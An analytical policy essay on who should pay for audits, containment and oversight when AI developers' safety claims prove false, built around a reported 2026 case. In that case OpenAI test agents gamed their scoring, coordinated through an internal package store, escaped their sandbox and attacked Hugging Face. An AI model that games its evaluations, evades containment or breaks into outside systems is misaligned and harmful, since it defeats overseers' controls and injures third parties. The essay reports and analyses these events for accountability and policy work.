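# Who pays for audits, containment and oversight when an AI developer's safety claims prove false

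## What a false safety claim costs, and who bears the cost at present

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly make safety claims to the public, customers, investors and governments, describing what a model can do, how they test it, and how they contain it during testing. Outsiders can rarely check these claims because the model, the logs and the staff who ran the tests are inside the company. When a claim proves false, someone has to pay for experts to establish the facts, engineers to stop the system, and people to monitor the company afterwards, possibly for years. The law seldom settles in advance who pays. In July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, each party mostly paid its own costs.

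### What makes a claim false

A safety claim is false if it was untrue or misleading when the developer made it. Suppose a developer's managers publish the claim "our test environment keeps models off the internet". They are lying if they have just read a report of a model getting out. If nobody has ever had a capable model try to get out, they have no evidence for the claim, and even if they sincerely believe it, they mislead anyone who takes it for a test result.

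Suppose the developer tests the environment competently and says it expects the barrier to hold against next year's model. That model then gets through using a software flaw nobody knew about. The forecast failed, but the developer made it honestly and said nothing untrue.

Promises are harder to classify as false claims. A developer that promises to monitor every test and then does not has broken its promise, but the promise was false when made only if the developer never meant to keep it or had no means to. If the developer keeps saying "we monitor every test", it is making a new, false claim. A current dispute in California is about a promise. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May and promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one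 to three, in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that the company has broken the law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any major model since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did evaluate those models under a separate internal policy.

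Some of these failings cost much more to prove than others. Anyone can spot a missing risk tier by reading the published documents, and because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, the state doesn't have to prove what OpenAI intended in May. Proving a lie takes emails, meeting notes and testimony, and getting them usually requires subpoenas and lawyers.

### Four separate bills

In an external audit, people from outside the company examine its systems, records or practices against stated criteria to find out what is true. Auditing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) can be a large job. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says a thorough inquiry into a misbehaving agent would need: the ability to run every model involved and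 reproduce its behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches through the training data. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what difference they made, which can mean repeating some of the training.

Containment means stopping the harm. Engineers isolate or shut down the system, trace where it went, warn the people affected and repair their machines. This work can't wait for a finding of fault, so whoever is closest to the harm pays at first and argues afterwards about who should bear the cost.

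Oversight comes afterwards, when a regulator, a court or a monitor (an outside person or firm appointed to check that a company complies with an order or settlement) supervises the developer. Somebody pays for the supervision as long as it lasts.

The last cost is compensation for victims. Ordinary damages law mostly deals with it, but it is paid from the same funds as the other costs. If a developer is close to insolvency or its insurance policy has a cap, paying victims more leaves less for audits, and vice versa.

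### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures how well its models can hack by having them attack test software inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout. No court had ruled on the allegation when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared in November 2026. In the 21 July post that admitted the escape, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment".

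Agents could reach the internet from their sandboxes through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store from which they could install software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's fullest narrative account, dates the first trouble to May, when agents in training began using Artifactory to leave one another notes and send requests to the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. The leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing there. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to delete the notes, and testing resumed.

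By 8 July the agents had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scoring worked. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

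Hugging Face detected the attack itself and was already containing it before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face's staff closed the security hole, removed the intruder and told law enforcement. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents these were. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its investigators made the link to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August, may reconcile the two accounts. It reports that OpenAI investigated, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and learned from the answer that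 Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Whether OpenAI made a false safety claim may have a different answer for the sandbox than for the monitoring. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. That sounds like a failed forecast, at least until staff saw agents on the internet in late May. Any assurance after that date is harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also concedes that the monitoring tools it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That concession is damaging if OpenAI promised constant oversight, as California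 alleges.

### Who has paid so far

OpenAI has borne most of the cost of working out what its agents did. Its staff told the Black Hat security conference in August that they had used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models) to have AI tools read more than 7 billion logs. Three infrastructure experts valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) gives about $7 million as a likely figure. The experts' range equals $1.33 to $5 an hour, which is roughly what the computing costs OpenAI. An outside auditor would pay OpenAI's selling price, so the same search would cost more than three times as much if the 70% margin that Forlini cites applies. It is also unclear whether the $7 million was extra spending, since OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research budget. The estimate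 leaves out staff time and the fees of outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike, and no figures have been published for either.

Containment also delayed OpenAI's work. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It has cited "significant cost" without giving a sum. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the closest available figure for continuing supervision, reporting that the extra monitoring takes about 20% more computing during development. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers directly. The percentage is hard to convert into dollars because the base is undisclosed, and it covers the company's monitoring of itself, which is no substitute for a regulator or an independent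 monitor.

Hugging Face has published no cost figure. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists. They ran an open-weight model on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, because the commercial models they tried first refused to analyse the attack code. Those models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

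Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted computing power that the Hugging Face community could use to build defences, and he had not sued. The figure is therefore not a measure of what the break-in cost. OpenAI has helped with the forensic work and given Hugging Face access to its restricted security tools, but it had not publicly agreed to the $100 million when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*.

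Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI instead of the two initially planned. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, so their own organisations presumably paid their wages, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a later statement by OpenAI that it had "commissioned" an independent report. That word could easily give readers the wrong impression that OpenAI paid the researchers a fee.

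The terms of that inquiry matter as much as its price. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything non-public, although the researchers say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. The earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes were all out of scope, and so was confirming what OpenAI said in its own report. The public got a detailed account of how the agents behaved. It did not get an outside check on what OpenAI had claimed about its monitoring. (Four outside assessors are now to work with OpenAI, with what Mother Jones describes as limited access.)

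That check has largely fallen to public bodies, at public expense. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California opened a formal investigation. None of these states has said what the work costs. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages; OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively. If California is right, each inadequate answer means more hours of work for state-paid lawyers.

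Public bodies have also paid for containment. In a separate incident in late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, detected unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI models. Its staff isolated the machines and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour. No one has published the cost of that response either, or the smaller costs of the July attack, such as those to the other online services whose accounts the agents used and to the firm that makes Artifactory, which had flaws to fix.

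### Who can make a developer pay

So far each party has paid because it faced the problem directly, and no court has ordered OpenAI to reimburse anyone. Forcing one party to cover another's costs takes legal authority. A regulator can demand only what the legislature has authorized it to demand. A court can order the losing side in a dispute brought before it to pay, to stop or to put something right, but usually after the damage has occurred and only on proof. A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can investigate and sue, but generally needs a judge's order or a settlement before a company has to pay.

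A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state as punishment for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Under SB 53 it can reach $1 million per violation. The money does not automatically fund an audit, and it does not pay to repair damaged servers. A consent order is an order that a company accepts in a settlement, with an agency or in court, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The parties negotiate its terms, which can include duties that a penalty does not, such as hiring and paying for a monitor.

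## Why the developer should pay, and when someone else should

A legislature could decide in advance to assign these costs to the developer whose claim was false, all developers together, taxpayers, the industry's investors and insurers, or philanthropists. The case for starting with the developer comes mostly from environmental policy, where governments have long had to deal with expensive emergencies on private sites.

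### The polluter-pays principle

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution bears the cost of preventing and controlling it. The OECD's non-binding *Recommendation concerning the Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) extends this to accidents at hazardous industrial sites. Before an accident, the operator pays for the reasonable precautions that the authorities require. Afterwards, the operator usually pays for the emergency work at first, even if the cause is still disputed. If someone else turns out to be liable, that party reimburses the operator. If the sole cause was something like an unforeseeable natural disaster, the authorities may excuse the operator from paying.

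The recommendation also allows authorities to charge a particular site for exceptional measures, such as detailed inspections, if the measures are reasonable and directly connected with accidents. This is similar to charging a developer for an external audit and later oversight. The recommendation does not cover compensation for victims.

The word "operator" is harder to apply to AI. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the institute was running the tests. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds two more candidates, the cloud provider and a company that customises someone else's model. A law that copied the OECD's rule would have to specify which of them pays first.

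Without a law, market pressure is unlikely to make developers pay for harm to outsiders. LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that harmed users can take their business elsewhere, but outsiders have no such leverage. Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense, since its losses did not come from anything it had bought from OpenAI.

A developer should pay to contain whatever escapes from a leaky sandbox, even if it told the whole truth about the sandbox. A false claim matters more for audits and oversight. Once a developer has given the public a false account of its own safety, nobody can rely on its next account without checking, and the developer caused the expense of that checking.

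### Who knows the risk, and who can escape the bill

A second argument comes from economics. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities: liability, which makes people pay after they do harm, and regulation, which sets rules beforehand. He identifies four considerations for choosing between them: whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay in full for the harm it causes, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

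Developers usually know far more than regulators about their own models. Liability makes use of this by leaving the choice of precautions to the developer. The advantage has limits, as OpenAI's handling of the Artifactory outage showed. Liability is also cheaper to enforce. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) shows that courts applying a negligence rule examine a firm's behaviour only when harm occurs, so they examine fewer firms and can look at each more closely.

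The developer's chance of escaping liability supports the opposite conclusion. If a sandbox is weaker than the developer says but nothing gets out, there is no victim who could sue. Even when something does get out, victims may not know which developer it came from. Hugging Face did not know for several days.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the problem in symbols. A firm spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h. Society would like the firm to minimise

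x + p(x) · h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if the firm has assets of only y, and the chance that it faces a suit is q, it will minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer with $1 billion could do $4 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of facing a suit. When it decides how much to spend on safety, it counts only $500 million of the $4 billion.

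Regulation avoids that dilution, but Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is and so sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones. In the model, combining liability with regulation usually gives the best result. Liability pushes the riskier firms beyond the minimum standard, so the regulator can set a lower minimum than it would without liability. If firms escape liability too easily, liability adds nothing to regulation.

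For safety claims, this supports both giving a regulator power to demand an audit before anyone is hurt and making the developer liable afterwards. It doesn't settle who should pay for the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Shavell in arguing that AI companies should fund the bodies that governments designate to check them, because the companies know the risks and may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. That argument goes further than Shavell's comparison. The paper also gives a more direct reason, which is that the companies introduce the risk and take the profit.

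### When someone else should pay

Charging the developer at fault requires knowing who that is. Routine audits take place before anyone has done anything wrong, so a fee on all developers is the natural way to fund them. Shared payment also suits harm that nobody can trace to one model. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* imagines a rise in cyberattacks that investigators can partly attribute to advances in AI, and argues that the developers of the models behind those advances should pay part of the public cost of recovery. It calls this attribution a big assumption.

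Other developers could also pay when the responsible one cannot. An essay in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which frontier developers together cover damages from a catastrophe that exceed what the responsible firm can pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would also shift some safety governance from slow regulators to firms that are better placed to do it. Developers who might have to pay for a rival's disaster would have a reason to care whether its sandboxes are secure. But careful firms would subsidise careless ones, so the arrangement works better as a backstop than as the first source of payment. The OECD accepts this kind of pooling as consistent with the polluter-pays principle.

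Often only the state can pay at once, using taxpayers' money. The OECD's text warns authorities not to neglect their responsibilities merely because no law lets them charge a fee. It also makes sense for the state to pay for work that benefits everyone, such as developing test methods, and for an inquiry that clears the developer. But if the state never recovers its emergency costs from a developer at fault, it has subsidised the false claim.

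Investors gain when a developer saves money on safety, so it seems fair that they should lose money when its safety claims prove false. They normally do, because whatever the company pays reduces the value of their shares. But some safety claims are made to investors, and when one of those is false, a charge on the company falls partly on the people it misled. Insurers differ because they accept the risk for a premium. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that mandatory liability insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their assessments of risk. That helps only if insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one and charge accordingly. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium whether or not its claims are true, and the insurer bears the loss.

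Philanthropists can pay for scrutiny that no government has ordered and no developer has bought. The unpaid inquiry by METR and Redwood researchers came close to this, but OpenAI still set its scope, and donor funding would not have changed that. Donations also spare the developer a cost it caused. They are better spent on research and training auditors than on a particular company's bill.

### How large a bill would deter

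Making the developer repay the costs is fair to whoever advanced the money. Whether it would discourage false claims depends on how much a false claim saves the developer, how much the developer would have to repay, and how likely the truth is to come out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false claim saves a developer $50 million, perhaps because it skips a monitoring system that it says it has. There is a one in four chance that the truth comes out, in which case the audit, containment and oversight cost $40 million.

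The developer's expected bill is a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million. It saves $50 million, so on average the false claim leaves it $40 million better off. Even if detection were certain, the developer would repay $40 million and still be $10 million ahead.

| What the developer pays if caught | Total payment | Expected payment | Average gain from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs only | $40m | $10m | $40m |
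| Costs plus the $50m saved | $90m | $22.5m | $27.5m |
| Four times the costs | $160m | $40m | $10m |
| Costs plus a $160m penalty | $200m | $50m | nil |

The standard remedy is to multiply the penalty by four. Under what Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls the multiplier principle, the right penalty is the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so a one-in-four chance makes it four times the harm. That is too little here, because the developer saved more than the $40 million it cost others. An economist could defend a choice that saves $50 million and costs others $40 million only if $40 million were the whole harm, and that figure leaves out the danger to people who relied on the claim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, also recognise a separate reason for extra damages, which is to remove gains that a wrongdoer had no right to make. On that basis,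 the penalty should be set by the $50 million saving, and with a one-in-four chance of punishment the developer has to face a total payment of more than $200 million.

By comparison, a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 would raise the expected bill only from $10 million to $10.25 million.

A one-in-four chance of discovery may be somewhat pessimistic. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about one-third of corporate frauds come to light, based on the extra scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the audit firm collapsed. False safety claims might be easier or harder to discover than false accounts, but the break-even payment falls from $200 million to $150 million if one in three is discovered, and to $100 million if one in two is.

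Better detection can therefore replace part of the penalty. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators mattered more in exposing fraud than the obvious watchdogs, such as auditors and investors. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a monetary reward. Evidence about an AI developer's safety claims is mostly internal, so paying whistleblowers may be a cheap way to make a moderate penalty effective.

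Craswell thinks that multipliers are almost never necessary. His main reason is that firms that behave better are often less likely to be punished, which already rewards them. In his example, a firm can replace a 1% risk of a $6 million toxic leak with a 1% risk of a $5 million leak, which is worth $10,000 to society. If the change also cuts the firm's chance of being punished for a leak from 25% to 10%, its expected damages fall from $15,000 to $5,000. Without a multiplier, the firm therefore saves the same $10,000 that society gains.

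The table already gives honest developers that reward in full, because it assumes that they never pay. Suppose instead that an honest developer has a 5% chance of a court wrongly finding that it made a false claim. Lying then raises the chance of paying by only 20 percentage points, so the payment needed to remove the profit rises from $200 million to $250 million. An honest developer would face an expected cost of $12.5 million just for making the claim, so large penalties deter honest developers too unless courts' findings are accurate.

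### What should trigger the bill

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bills firms on an inspector's opinion that they are in material breach of the law. HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* explains that the inspector notifies the firm in writing, with reasons, and the firm then pays by the hour for the original visit, specialist advice and follow-up work. A firm with no material breach pays nothing. According to HSE's *Guidance on the application of Fee for Intervention (FFI)* (2022), the fee is meant to move some of the cost of regulation from the public to those who break the law.

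A regulator that earns money by finding breaches invites suspicion. Designing Buildings' *40% increase in HSE cost recovery invoices* reports speculation in 2015 that HSE was using the scheme to make up for budget cuts. The panel that heard disputes originally had two HSE staff and one outsider, according to WorkNest, and critics said it lacked impartiality. The facilities company OCS Group took HSE to court over how it handled challenges, and CWU's *HSE Settles Judicial Review Brought by OCS Group on FFI Charges* (2017) reports that they settled before the hearing. The panel now consists of a lawyer and two other members from outside HSE. HSE's *What if I don't agree with my invoice?* says that HSE refunds a firm if its challenge succeeds and otherwise charges it for the panel's time as well.

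The average invoice to construction companies in August 2015 was a little over £700. An inspector's opinion, with a right of appeal, is probably enough for a bill of that size. A developer facing a bill of $40 million, let alone $200 million, will want a court or an independent tribunal to decide, and there are good reasons to allow that.

The standard of proof can rise with the sum. Documented grounds for doubt, such as a leaked log that contradicts a published claim, should be enough to start an audit. The ordinary civil standard, proof that the claim was more likely false than not, seems right for repayment. A penalty of several times the cost should require stronger proof, and many US states already require "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages. A stricter standard protects honest developers but also lets more guilty ones escape punishment. If it cut the chance of punishment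 in the example from one in four to one in eight, the payment needed to deter them would double to $400 million.

Legislators also have to decide whether the developer must have been at fault to be liable. Axios describes this as a core dispute. Some would hold companies strictly liable for whatever their agents do, while others would do so only if the companies failed to take reasonable precautions. An editorial in DT Next compares strict liability to owning a tiger. If it bites a neighbour, the owner pays, however well he trained or guarded it. Proving carelessness is hard in a young field. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that developers are now generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm, and few precautions against escaping agents are well established.

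Whether the developer should pay depends on the type of cost. It should repay the cost of containment whether or not it was at fault, because its system caused the emergency. It should pay for the audit and later oversight if its safety claim was false, even if its managers believed the claim, because outsiders then have to do the checking. It should pay a penalty only if it was careless or dishonest. If an honest forecast turned out to be wrong, the developer would pay only for containment.

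Someone has to pay for the audit that tests a developer's claim before anyone knows whether the claim was false. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority avoids this problem by making the firm pay whenever the authority requires a review by an outside expert, or "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues propose a reserve inside an industry fund. Its administrator would release the money on documented evidence of risk, and no funder could veto the release. The reserve could pay for the audit first and recover the money from the developer if the claim proved false. If the audit cleared the developer, the industry would bear the cost and the developer would get back anything it had advanced. The auditor would earn the same fee either way, which would remove the incentive that made HSE's critics suspicious. A refund could reasonably exclude the cost of extra work that the developer caused by losing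 records or obstructing the auditors.

### Disclosure, prices and small firms

If developers have to pay for false claims, they may make fewer claims that anyone can check. A cautious lawyer will prefer "We take containment seriously" to "Our sandbox blocks all internet access", because only the second can be tested. The risk is greatest when courts make mistakes, since even an honest developer then saves money by saying nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, citing case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Those industries differ from AI in how much regulators require them to disclose, so the case studies are weak evidence about what AI developers would disclose voluntarily.

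The better reply is to prevent developers from staying silent. Besides the framework that SB 53 already requires, a legislature could require specific statements about testing, monitoring and containment, which independent evaluations would then test. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends mandatory evaluations where warranted, partly as a check on false claims. A lower penalty for developers who promptly correct their own errors would also help, because otherwise a developer that discovers a mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

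Customers may end up paying. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers rather than the employees responsible. To some extent, this is intended under the polluter-pays principle, since the OECD wants a product's price to include the cost of controlling its pollution. If every developer pays the same fee, they can all raise their prices together, but a developer that pays alone for its own false claim will find the cost harder to pass on because its rivals don't have to cover it.

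Small firms have a stronger complaint about routine audits than about charges for false claims. One business group told NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would burden a start-up far more than OpenAI. Other commenters replied that this is modest beside the cost of developing a system, and that tiered audits and shared standards would reduce it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees on a sliding scale. Under a charge for false claims, a small firm whose claims are true pays nothing, provided it gets its refund. Lowering the charge for small firms that do make false claims is harder to justify, because a small developer can still do great harm and has fewer assets to lose.

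The last objection is that auditors are more independent when they are publicly funded. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, but the problem is mainly that the developer chooses and instructs the auditor. A public body can take the developer's money and choose and instruct the auditor itself. Publicly funded bodies also face pressure, since a government can cut their budgets if it dislikes their findings. Mixed funding is one compromise. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and keeps its research and review committees independent of both.

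## Audits paid for by the developer

A developer that wants outsiders to check its safety claims usually finds them itself, agrees terms with them in private and pays at least part of the cost. Accountants audit companies under similar arrangements, but the law sets many of the terms of those audits, while an AI developer negotiates most of the terms itself.

A developer can influence an audit's result through the fee, but it can also choose a friendly auditor, keep an awkward subject out of scope, withhold logs or strike out findings. These other methods work even when the auditor takes no money. So besides asking who pays, it helps to ask who chooses the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and decides what the public may read.

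### How evaluators are funded

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations that assess frontier models rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing but does not sell audits. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million target. Its donors include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, some current and former employees of frontier developers (though no executives), and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems. Two of the paper's authors work for that insurer, and the paper suggests that insurers might pay for audits.

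METR relies on donations and says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Developers do give it access to their models and free use of them. That use can be worth a lot, as in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it came to $400,000, but METR's staff do not depend on a developer for their wages.

An evaluator's donors can have a financial interest in its findings even if the developer never pays the evaluator, because a donor with shares in the developer could lose money from a harsh report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose founders include METR, AVERI and Transluce, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry. He also complains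 that the Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

OpenAI pays some outside testers and sets out its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The marketing firm Stan Ventures summarises the terms as direct funding or subsidised computing that does not depend on favourable results. The policy is a year older than OpenAI's current programme and does not establish that any particular assessor in that programme receives a fee.

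### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from the AI evaluator METR "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

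METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These are strong terms for a voluntary arrangement, but Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement.

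Most of Anthropic's evaluators get less access than METR, which UA.News places alone at the top of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the bottom, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader told only that "independent evaluators" checked a model cannot tell which level they were on.

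Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer. This condition seems to exclude Accenture. The letter allows evaluators to charge fees, provided that no payment or reward depends on the findings.

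A developer can limit what a study discloses even when it isn't paying for the study, as a separate METR assessment of Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the researchers had about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This work began before the embedded programme and had weaker terms. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

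METR could disclose the redactions and state its main conclusions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors also had to trust the conclusion.

Bak-Coleman also points to one evaluator on the study who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time, so the accurate answer was "No". Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past years too. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

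### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Scope | Publication | Fee from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
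| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | None stated |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | After OpenAI redacts confidential material | METR accepts no compensation |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | None stated |
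| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | None stated |

It is therefore unclear whether Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire works for a fee, for free computing or for nothing. The press reports of the deal do not mention any fees either.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and selects the employees whom the team may interview. Apollo's assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet,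 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a month. If Apollo can verify this from the logs, it can report it. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it weakens the testimony that outsiders most need when a developer's records are incomplete.

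Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired have criticised the programme. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Another, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

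An audit's scope matters most for exposing a false safety claim. Apollo will test four of OpenAI's claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could discover if one of these is false. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and the Midas Project disputes that it does. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run.

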